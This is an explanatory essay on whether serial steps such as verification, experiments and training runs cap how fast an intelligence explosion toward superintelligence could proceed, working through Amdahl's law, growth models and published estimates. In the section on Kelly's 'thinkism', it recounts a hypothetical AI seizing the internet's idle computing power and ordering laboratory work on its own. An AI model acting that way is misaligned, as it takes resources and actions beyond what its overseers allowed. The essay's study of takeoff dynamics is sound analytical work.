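# Does digesting knowledge, more than raw capability, limit how fast superintelligence arrives?

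## What does it mean for the digestion of knowledge to limit superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The statistician I. J. Good described something close to it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term for an intellect that thinks far better than people do in almost every field they care about. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a stricter definition, which requires a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

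Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, lists his categories of takeoff by length: decades or centuries for slow, months or years for moderate, and minutes to days for fast. From here on, "fast" means days to months, which includes some of what Bostrom called moderate. Writers also disagree about when takeoff ends. According to *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, it ends only when the AI is also capable enough to control the fate of civilization, which could be much later.

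The case for speed starts from Good's observation that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that outdoes people at all such work can therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines can design better ones again. Good called the resulting self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress an "intelligence explosion". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) warned in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* that an AI "might increase in intelligence extremely fast".

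In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which progress comes from better algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays fixed. They do so because new hardware takes years to build, whereas developers can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately.

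### Finding an answer and digesting it

In this debate, intelligence means skill at finding answers, and knowledge means the answers already established. A brilliant newcomer to a field has a lot of intelligence but little of the relevant knowledge. The sceptics' argument is about how quickly anyone, human or machine, can turn intelligence into knowledge.

Digesting a new result means turning it into knowledge that later work can rely on. This consists of verifying the result, organising it so that people or machines can find it and see what it applies to, and integrating it with what they already know.

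A home baker hears from a friend that dough needs far less yeast if it rests overnight. Hearing the tip takes ten seconds. Verifying it means baking a loaf, which takes a night. Organising it means writing it in the recipe book beside the right doughs, with a note on the flour and the kitchen temperature. Integrating it means working out that the pizza dough can change too, that an old rule about warm water no longer holds, and that baking day now starts the evening before. A cleverer baker will do the writing and working-out faster, and may choose a more informative test loaf, but the dough still has to rest overnight. Ten bakers can try ten variants in one night, but if they need to see how one loaf turned out before mixing the next, each loaf adds another night. This is serial time, the time taken by steps that must follow one another, and extra workers or chips cannot shorten it.

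*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on how scientists work with AI, describes a mismatch between how quickly AI can produce research and how long that research can take to check. A system can produce a derivation or a data analysis within moments, while finding out whether it is reliable may mean reading the original sources, reproducing a result or running an experiment. The length of the output is a poor guide to the effort of checking it. A brief answer can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, and a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. More capable models help with the checking, but they also produce more interconnected material to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) adds that a better checker still has to go through the results one by one, and that verifying a complex claim is harder to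 divide among parallel workers than generating a plausible-looking one. These arguments are based on the structure of the work and leave open how large the mismatch is.

Skipping the checks lets errors compound when later work builds on unverified results. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) calculates that if each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

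### Digestion by people and digestion by machines

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from not specifying who digests the knowledge. Human digestion is the work of people and institutions, such as referees, textbooks, seminars, and regulators. Machine digestion is the same work when AI systems do it for themselves.

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) consider how humans digest knowledge. They distinguish findings that scientists have verified from findings that scientists understand, and they argue that an archive of correct AI-generated results that nobody can explain would fail one of the basic aims of science. They also accept that people can use what they do not understand. Doctors relied on general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. A backlog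 in human understanding can therefore grow very long without stopping people from using the results. The same holds for AI research. If an AI system can check a new training method and build it into its successor, the lack of human understanding of why the method works is alarming for other reasons, but it slows progress only where people insist on understanding the method before they allow the next step.

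Machines also have some clear advantages in digesting knowledge. Genewein and colleagues point out that engineers can copy an AI system along with its memory, that many copies can pool their experience, and that developers can train the next model on the papers, tools and proofs the last one produced. A human field has to teach each new member from the beginning. But some steps are slow for machines too. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and Genewein and colleagues note that even purely digital researchers running at superhuman speed have to wait for experimental results, though less so when the experiments are simulations.

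### Three claims of different strength

"Digestion limits superintelligence" may mean three things. The weak claim is that digestion delays takeoff. The middle claim is that it caps the speed-up that more intelligence can produce. The strong claim is that it stops progress from accelerating at all.

The three claims need different evidence. The weak claim requires only one slow step that AI developers cannot avoid. People who take an intelligence explosion seriously will accept this claim, and Chan and colleagues list time-intensive processes among four frictions, along with diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, and tasks that resist automation. The middle claim requires a slow step that better AI can neither shorten by much nor do without. The strong claim requires the slow work to grow at least as fast as AI speeds up everything else, so that there is no overall speedup. A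 week's wait for a laboratory result therefore supports the weak claim. It offers little support for the middle claim until someone shows that a smarter system could not have skipped that experiment or designed a quicker one, and it offers none for the strong claim.

### "Thinkism" and "superknowledge"

The argument has no single founder, but the technology writer Kevin Kelly made an early version of it in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. Kelly was responding to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's idle computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few hours more, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later has the parts of a working nanodevice. He imagined such an AI arriving on 12 February 2045 and predicted that "not much" would happen the next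 day.

Kelly's reason is that ageing, cancer and nuclear fusion are problems of missing data. Nobody can work out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take time because they can go no faster than the organism's metabolism. He thinks simulation doesn't avoid this delay, because someone has to test the simulation against the slow process it imitates.

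Kelly grants that AI will speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, which puts most of his essay between the weak claim and the middle one. For the sciences he names, the essay is persuasive. But his examples are too narrow to support his closing prediction that the great transformation will always be near and never arrive. All of them are physical, and none involves an AI improving its own software. One part of the scenario he mocked also looks less far-fetched now that AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that Genewein and colleagues count as superhuman in its one domain, can predict the shapes of proteins. However, AlphaFold was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, which supports Kelly's argument.

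Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion in *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post from December of the same year. He argued that once an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to improve, the process should either peter out or go "FOOM", his word for running away. Gradual improvement would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. He contrasted the brains of human ancestors, which grew fivefold over about five million years, with an AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

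A reader replied that such an AI could generate many hypotheses but would still have to test them, citing the Large Hadron Collider. Another doubted that there was any narrow range to hit, since the growth rate in Yudkowsky's equation can take any value. The middle claim describes exactly the outcome Yudkowsky thought improbable, in which progress speeds up considerably and then the slow steps set its pace. His post does contain the beginnings of an answer to Kelly, which is that people use the experimental data they already have inefficiently, so a better mind might get much further before it needed more.

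A later post on an online forum places the obstacle after superintelligence arrives. It coins the term "superknowledge" for the true facts about the world that a superintelligence would need before it could devise disruptive technologies. In the post's example, the stability of a self-replicating nanobot turns out to depend on the exact ratio of carbon to calcium in human cell membranes. If nobody has measured that ratio accurately enough, the AI must wait until somebody does. The post exempts mathematics, and also AI development, because most progress in AI can happen inside computers. On this account, AI could become superintelligent quickly and then lack the facts it needs for a long time, so the need for superknowledge is not a reason to expect superintelligence itself to arrive slowly.

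### What a slow step does to the total

Bostrom's model of takeoff has the rate of improvement equal to "optimization power", the effort going into making the system smarter, divided by "recalcitrance", how hard the system is to improve. With recalcitrance steady, twice the effort gives twice the rate, however much effort there already is. Steps that take serial time break that rule. The standard way to calculate by how much is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show how little extra processors help a program if part of it has to run in sequence. If a share p of the work goes k times faster and the rest goes at its old speed, then

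speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and writing code and 10 spent waiting for tests. An AI does the 90 days' work 1,000 times faster, in a little over two hours, but the tests still take 10 days. The project now takes about 10.1 days, so it finishes about 9.9 times faster. Making the AI another thousand times faster would save only about two more hours.

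| Share of the work that speeds up | How much faster it goes | Speed-up of the whole | A 100-day project now takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 50 days |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times | 19 days |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 10.1 days |
| 90% | 1,000,000 times | just under 10 times | 10 days |
| 99% | 1,000 times | 91 times | 1.1 days |

However large k becomes, the speed-up never passes 1/(1 − p), which is 10 when a tenth of the work stays slow. This limit is the exact form of the middle claim. It doesn't support the strong claim, because a tenfold speed-up in research is still large. The forum post on superknowledge makes a rougher version of the same calculation, in which half of science's resources go into experiments and infinitely fast thinking would therefore double its speed. The post calls that estimate extremely conservative, because a superintelligence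 would also design better experiments and drop unnecessary ones.

Liang applies Amdahl's reasoning to people who direct AI systems. The slow share is the fraction of decisions that are new enough for a human to have to make. In Liang's model, better AI lowers the human effort per decision, but total human effort still grows in proportion to the task. Liang uses this to explain a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. Routine work shrinks enormously, but the insights that connect one routine phase to the next have to happen in order, so the progress takes years rather than months. The model assumes that humans supply the goals and check the output, and Liang puts an AI that does both for itself outside the model's scope.

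Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work. A laboratory with a thousand times more thinking available might instead run many more projects at once, each at the old pace, or think much harder before each test. That helps when the projects are independent. It helps less when each version of an AI must be complete before it can start on the next, because the wait then recurs in every round, the length of which is called the generation time.

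The main reply to the argument is that the slow share may shrink. Genewein and colleagues pair each bottleneck they list with something that might ease it. For example, research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, but more capable AI may choose better hypotheses and need fewer experiments. Human-written data run short, but simulations and the AI's own attempts can supply more. To address long training runs, Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, and using training methods that reach a given level with less computation. Liang says that automatic checking, as with computer-verified proofs, and AI that keeps learning during a task would weaken the bottleneck in human effort.

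None of these is guaranteed to work. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far the workarounds for training runs can go, and Genewein and colleagues regard evaluating superhuman systems quickly and across all their abilities as an unsolved problem. But the reply can hold even if some of the work stays slow. Suppose, for illustration, that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would take ten years at today's pace, and that AI does most of the work 1,000 times faster. If a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, the transition takes about a year, which is too long to count as a fast takeoff. If only a hundredth does, it takes forty days.

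## What does a minimum time per round do to an intelligence explosion?

Under Amdahl's law, research speeds up by a fixed multiple, say ten. The case for a fast takeoff is that the multiple keeps growing, because the research improves the AI that does it.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from an AI system that can do every task in AI software research. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the company can then use the training chips to run a huge number of copies. They estimate that the chips behind a frontier model of early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and expect this to reach many millions within a few years. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software was then doubling about every six months, and guess that these copies would cut the doubling time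 to a month or two.

That is a single jump. Whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards depends on two opposing effects: each improvement adds to the AI workforce but makes the next one harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would take 8 months in total. If the number triples each time instead, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. In this model, progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time.

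### The growth equation

The usual way to write this feedback is

dA/dt = k·A^p

where A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, k is a constant and p is the strength of the feedback. There are three regimes:

- If p is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time.
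- If p is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant ratio, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. On a graph, the curve has a vertical asymptote there.

In every case, each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before it. People who use these models expect the equation to fail before capability becomes infinite, but they claim that real progress could follow the curve for a long way first.

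The value of p comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating each other's work and getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers can keep A growing exponentially. If β is 1, they add the same amount to A every year, so its percentage growth shrinks.

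Now let AI do the research, and let A stand for the efficiency of its software. The amount of AI labour is then the stock of chips, C, times A. Putting C·A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

With the stock of chips fixed, this is the growth equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently, when λ/β is above 1.

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research, or how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Suppose research effort grows exponentially and A grows at a steady percentage rate. For that rate to stay steady, L^λ has to rise in step with A^β, so each doubling of research goes with λ/β doublings of A. Some papers use r for this ratio, while others use it for the exponent p. The two cross 1 together but otherwise differ. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how sharply it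 accelerates depends on p. For example, an r of 2 means a p of 1.5 if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, but only 1.25 if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25.

The table below assumes no duplicated effort (λ = 1) and a first doubling that takes 30 days.

| β | r | p | Each doubling takes | Asymptote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 times as long as the last | never |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | as long as the last | never |
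| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 232 days |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 102 days |
| 0.33 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.63 times as long | 81 days |

The strong claim, that digestion stops progress from accelerating at all, means that r is at most 1 when research includes the work of digestion. Even then, progress need not be slow. Eth and Davidson calculate that with an r of 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to the total annual improvement in AI when they wrote, including gains from more and better chips.

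Nobody knows r well. The closest evidence Eth and Davidson had was an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition between 2012 and 2022, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, from the research group Epoch AI. Similar estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures leave out some sources of progress, such as improvements made after the main training run, so Eth and Davidson raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments. That range includes values above and below 1, so it doesn't settle the argument for either side. They estimated a 30% to 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion if the stock of chips were frozen and society didn't intervene.

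### Why an asymptote needs rounds that shrink to nothing

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so the whole workforce gets better the moment an AI finds a better algorithm. In practice, AI improves in rounds, and each system has to be finished before it can contribute. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, works out what difference this makes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The essay focuses mostly on generation time, the length of a round.

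Call the length of the nth round T_n and the gain in capability from it ΔA_n. The essay's central theorem is that capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if

- the sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite, and
- the sum ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … is infinite.

The proof starts from the fact that every round ends with finite capability, however clever the AI. For capability to pass every finite level before a certain date, infinitely many rounds must fit in before then, so their lengths must add up to a finite total. If every round takes at least a day, at most 365 fit into a year, and 365 finite improvements add up to a finite gain. The second condition excludes gains that shrink so quickly that capability approaches a ceiling.

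Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time only if they shorten quickly enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on have a total length that grows without limit, but rounds of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on add up to about 1.64 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same distinction when he modelled faster computers designing faster computers. His model produced an asymptote if the nth generation was n² times as fast as the first, but not if it was only n times as fast.

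The two conditions are independent, so exceeding one doesn't make up for missing the other. In the first of Forethought's two extreme examples, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability by 2^A, a factor that itself explodes, but there is no asymptote. In the second, there is an asymptote even though each round adds only 1/n to capability, because the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01.

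In these examples, the asymptote has little to do with speed in practice. If capability starts at 1, the first process takes four rounds and about two units of time to reach a number with more than 600 digits. By then the second has reached only about 3, and its asymptote is still almost a hundred units of time away. The first is therefore far more worrying for anyone who has to live through takeoff.

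The theorem shows that accelerating growth does not imply an asymptote. In the simple growth equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. If rounds have a minimum length, growth can still be much faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity at a finite date. For example, if AI capability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date. Measurements over a limited period also cannot establish whether there is an asymptote, because the theorem's conditions concern the whole infinite series of rounds.

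### Solomonoff's example

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff built one of the first models of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that human computer scientists doubled computing power per dollar every four years. Adding an AI workforce of equal size would double the total effort and so halve the doubling time to two years. As computing gets cheaper, the same budget buys more artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper still. Depending on the budget, his equations reached infinity after about 4.6, 11 or 21.5 years. He warned that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, and predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

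In Forethought's simpler version of the idea, AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling of computing speed doubles the researchers' speed and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third takes 6 months, and so on, with computing speed reaching infinity at year 4.

Suppose now that no doubling can take less than three months, whether because of training, testing or anything else that can't go faster.

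| Doublings so far | Capability, compared with the start | Year reached without a floor | Year reached with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 times | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.88 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 times | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 9 | 512 times | 3.99 | 5 |
| no limit | infinite | 4 | never |

The minimum time per round makes no difference for the first three and three-quarter years. After that, capability grows 16-fold a year instead of becoming infinite at year 4. It reaches 32 times its starting level at year 4 and 512 times at year 5.

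This example illustrates the middle claim. Doublings begin at one every two years and end at one every three months, so progress becomes eight times faster and then holds that pace. How reassuring that is depends on how long the floor is. A floor of one year would limit growth to 2 times a year, while a floor of one month would allow about 4,000 times.

### How much a round can gain

The example assumes that every round exactly doubles capability. A minimum time per round limits growth to an exponential only if there is also a limit on how much one round can multiply capability.

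Jones's equation shows why. Let every round last the same time, and let the AI from the previous round do all the research in the current one. Solving the equation over a single round gives

A_(n+1) / A_n = (1 + K·A_n^(λ − β))^(1/β)

where K is a constant that depends on the length of the round and the number of chips. If r is 1, then λ − β is zero, and every round multiplies capability by the same factor. That is Solomonoff's example with the floor. If r is below 1, the factor shrinks from round to round. If r is above 1, it grows. Take λ = 1 and β = 0.5, and let the first round double capability. The next four rounds multiply it by about 2.5, 3.7, 7.8 and 36. Five rounds of three months each then raise capability more than 5,000 times, where steady doubling would raise it 32 times. There is still no asymptote, but it would be odd to say that the minimum round had capped anything.

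So a sceptic who relies on slow rounds also has to argue that the gain from each round stays within bounds. Eth and Davidson recognise this when they say the retraining problem is most serious if each generation of AI can build only a somewhat smarter successor and each successor needs a long training run. Forethought regards a roughly constant percentage gain per round as plausible but doesn't argue for it at length.

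Digestion gives one possible reason to doubt the huge jumps in the formula. To gain 36-fold in a single round, the old model would have to find a great many improvements and combine them in one new design, without ever having seen the new model run. Improvements that work separately may interfere with each other, and small trial runs reveal only part of this. A larger planned jump includes more undigested work. However, this argument isn't enough to calculate the largest jump that would work.

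If the gain per round stays constant, Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as the AI approaches the limits of its hardware, data or type of algorithm.

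A caveat for all these curves is that A stands for efficiency in the derivation of p, and Forethought points out that an explosion in efficiency isn't the same as one in intelligence. Looking only at efficiency may understate what would happen, since AI researchers could also make their successors smarter. It may also overstate what would happen, because much recent progress comes from training on tasks where a computer can score the answer, and even unlimited efficiency might leave AI no better than people at work that nobody knows how to score.

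### How short can training get?

The most obvious candidate for a minimum time per round is the time needed to train a new model. Developers first pretrain a frontier model for several months in a large data centre, where it learns to predict a vast body of text. They then fine-tune it to adjust its behaviour and improve particular skills, which has usually taken much less time.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) reports in *gw's Shortform* that outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. In the same comment, gw guesses that five to six months separated two recent OpenAI base models (models fresh from pretraining). The runs haven't been getting shorter. Forethought's figure for early 2025 was about three months, and Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

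Long rounds haven't prevented faster progress, however. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a note from the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its base models predict text from the company's own codebase. Their prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. gw suggests a mundane explanation, that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and two years of ordinary human research produced gains all at once, helped by spare computing power. If so, the acceleration came from a larger gain per round and may not recur, but it still shows that progress can speed up sharply while a round takes about half a year.

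Training runs last months partly because companies choose that length. In Epoch AI's model, a company has to finish a model by a given date and decides when to start. Starting earlier gives more training time but means using older chips and algorithms. Epoch first analysed this trade-off in *The Longest Training Run*. A forum post, *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, gives the solution: the best run lasts 1/g years, where g is the combined exponential rate at which chips and algorithms improve. Epoch currently estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and the price-performance of chips by a factor of 1.35. That makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best run about 8.6 months long. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch expects training runs to reach that length around 2027.

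The formula implies that faster progress shortens training runs, which favours a fast takeoff. If algorithms began to improve ten times as fast while chips kept to their present trend, 1/g would fall to about 32 days. A company that trained for three months would finish with a model built on obsolete methods. Eth and Davidson also expect shorter runs, since finishing early would bring much larger gains in an intelligence explosion. But 1/g is only the longest run worth doing, and the formula doesn't give the shortest run that would still produce a better model.

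A company can use better algorithms to shorten its training runs. In Eth and Davidson's example, training becomes 30 times more efficient, and the company uses a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. Gains of this size do occur. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI developer Magic, reports that the company matched the base model of the Chinese system DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less training computation. Used entirely for speed on the same chips, a gain like that would cut a 100-day run to two days. Magic instead went on to train with ten times more computation and got a better model. The industry as a whole has also used its efficiency gains so far to train better models.

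If each training run takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, even an unlimited number of runs takes a finite time. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later run is 10% shorter than the last, the total is 20 months. If each run is 25% shorter, the total is 8 months. From this they conclude that training would probably delay a software intelligence explosion without preventing it.

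Taken literally, their series requires runs that approach zero length, which Forethought's essay calls very unlikely. But a minimum well below today's run lengths would take a while to matter. Suppose runs start at two months, get 25% shorter each time and can't go below a week. The minimum takes effect only after eight runs and about seven months, and it then allows 52 runs a year. Training time rules out a fast takeoff only if the minimum is near present run lengths, and nobody has shown that it is.

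Another way round the problem is to improve AI without retraining it. Eth and Davidson list better prompts, short bouts of fine-tuning and better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps. Forethought doubts that these can sustain an intelligence explosion by themselves. Its essay compares loops that take decades, such as developing a successor to today's chip-making machines, with loops that take months for pretraining and seconds for scaffolding. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. A model that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding will eventually run out of improvements, because the underlying model stays the same. That seems right for scaffolding, but it is less clear for fine-tuning, which does change the model and which Eth and Davidson already saw becoming longer and more important to capability.

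### What retraining costs

Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) contains two very different estimates of the delay.

The first is about how many times software has to double before the pace of progress doubles. The note's central guess is five, which means a p of 1.2 in the growth equation. Retraining adds a second step to every round, and both steps have to take half as long for the whole round to take half as long. Five doublings of software halve the time the research step takes. A sixth halves the time the training step takes, because the company uses it to train an equally good model with half the computation. So the pace doubles after every six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more in the most explosive scenarios. For example, if one doubling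 would otherwise double the pace, retraining raises the number to two.

The second estimate gives much longer delays. It comes from a spreadsheet that models progress from the day AI takes over AI research until capability becomes infinite, a stand-in for whatever the real limit would be.

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | Months to infinity, no retraining | With a first training run of 100 days | With a first training run of 30 days |
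|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long here. The two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about the period before the explosion. The spreadsheet assumes that AI takes over research suddenly, when training still takes 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The first estimate assumes that companies have already been shortening their training runs as AI gradually took over more of the work. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs have become shorter before it starts, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

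The spreadsheet's assumptions also favor a fast takeoff more than the note's title suggests. In it, training accumulates, with each day's computation adding to an existing model. Training every model from scratch would presumably take longer, but neither estimate includes a minimum time per round, and both let training time keep shrinking as algorithms improve.

This is good evidence for the weak claim, because retraining slows the takeoff under every set of assumptions. In the middle row of the table, it lengthens the takeoff from five months to between ten and sixteen, which most people would no longer call fast. But the evidence doesn't support the strong claim, because in both estimates, progress that would have accelerated without retraining still accelerates with it.

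Both estimates also hold only if training can be spread over enough chips at once. Halving the computation in a training run halves its duration only if the company can keep the same number of chips busy. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so if the number of steps can't fall along with the computation, the run won't get shorter in proportion. Forethought's note concedes that in this case retraining could slow an explosion much more than either estimate implies.

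## How much thinking has to be done one step after another?

Like training steps, some thinking has to happen in order, because many conclusions depend on earlier ones. Even an AI that needed no new training run or laboratory result would need some serial time to think.

In *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), the pseudonymous computer scientist OMN argues that any mind, however clever, has to build its inferences in sequence. If a system discovers gravity in fewer steps than the shortest route from knowing nothing, it must have had some of the steps built in. A thinker can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it already has. For example, a child multiplies by repeated addition, then memorises the multiplication table and builds longer calculations on it. OMN thinks that intelligence consists mostly of such stored shortcuts, and that training an AI is slow because the system has to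 acquire them in order.

The argument is close to a tautology, which makes it hard to refute but also limits what follows from it. It shows that there must be a minimum number of steps, but not how many there are or how long each one takes. OMN admits that the number might be small, though it seems reasonable to assume that it is large. A reader of *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* replied with the example of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone and rediscovered some 400 years of human chess theory in about an afternoon. AlphaZero still had to play an enormous number of games against itself, but a computer plays them very quickly.

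The argument is also strongest for a mind that starts from nothing. An AI at the beginning of takeoff would start with most of what people have written down, so takeoff depends on how many further steps it needs to get from that knowledge to superintelligence.

### What a few frames of video can show

OMN was responding to a claim in Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, an Earth full of geniuses receives pictures from another universe, encoded in flickering stars at one bit a second. Each picture contains about four million bits, and the next arrives ten years later. After two pictures, physicists have plausible equations for how objects in that universe move. The third contains information about acceleration, which leads them to make a major revision. By the fifth, the pictures look almost exactly as they expect.

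Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used sensory data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might rank the theory below Newton's simpler one. He accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, but he thinks people are nowhere near that limit.

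A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the frames contain too little information. They show apples accelerating downwards, but they don't show that masses attract each other. A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than the gravity of another apple half a metre away. The apples could also be falling because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground simply pulls on everything. To arrive at Newton's theory, the AI would have to assume an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from the orbit of Mercury and from starlight passing the sun during an eclipse, and the frames would show neither. To illustrate the problem, titotal shows pictures of an apple and a blade of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without code for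 either theory of gravity.

titotal is right that the frames can't single out general relativity. However, the post attacks a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made, since it takes him to mean that the AI would give the theory a fairly high probability. Listing the right equations among many other candidates is a much smaller achievement, and it would be of little use until further observations favoured one of them.

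The dispute involves two separate limits. First, the data may not contain the answer. In OMN's example, someone with three siblings says that the first is male and the second female, and no amount of intelligence can then work out the sex of the third. Second, the data may contain the answer, but extracting it may take too much computation. More thinking helps only with the second limit. Overcoming the first requires new observations, which may mean waiting for a physical test.

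Yudkowsky's story is mostly about the first limit. Its geniuses have ten years to think about each picture and can draw on all of human mathematics, so the story offers little reason to think that a superintelligence could do the same work in a moment.

OMN illustrates the second limit with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains everything needed to solve it, but trying every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. Better methods can avoid most of that work, and the mathematician William Cook and his colleagues have used them to prove which route through 85,900 points is shortest. Much of the work can also be done in parallel, because different computers can check different routes at the same time.

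### Problems that resist extra processors

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference between parallel and serial work. Several people can fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at once, but in a hard puzzle the squares depend on each other, so the helpers have to wait for other squares to be filled in. Solving many easy puzzles may take as much total work as solving one hard one, but only the easy ones go faster with more helpers.

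Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, makes this precise. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Some problems in P also parallelise well, meaning that with a manageable number of processors, the time to solve them grows only like a power of the logarithm of the size. The base-two logarithm of one million is about 20, so a parallel machine might solve a problem of that size in 20², or 400, parallel steps, where a single processor needs at least a million steps.

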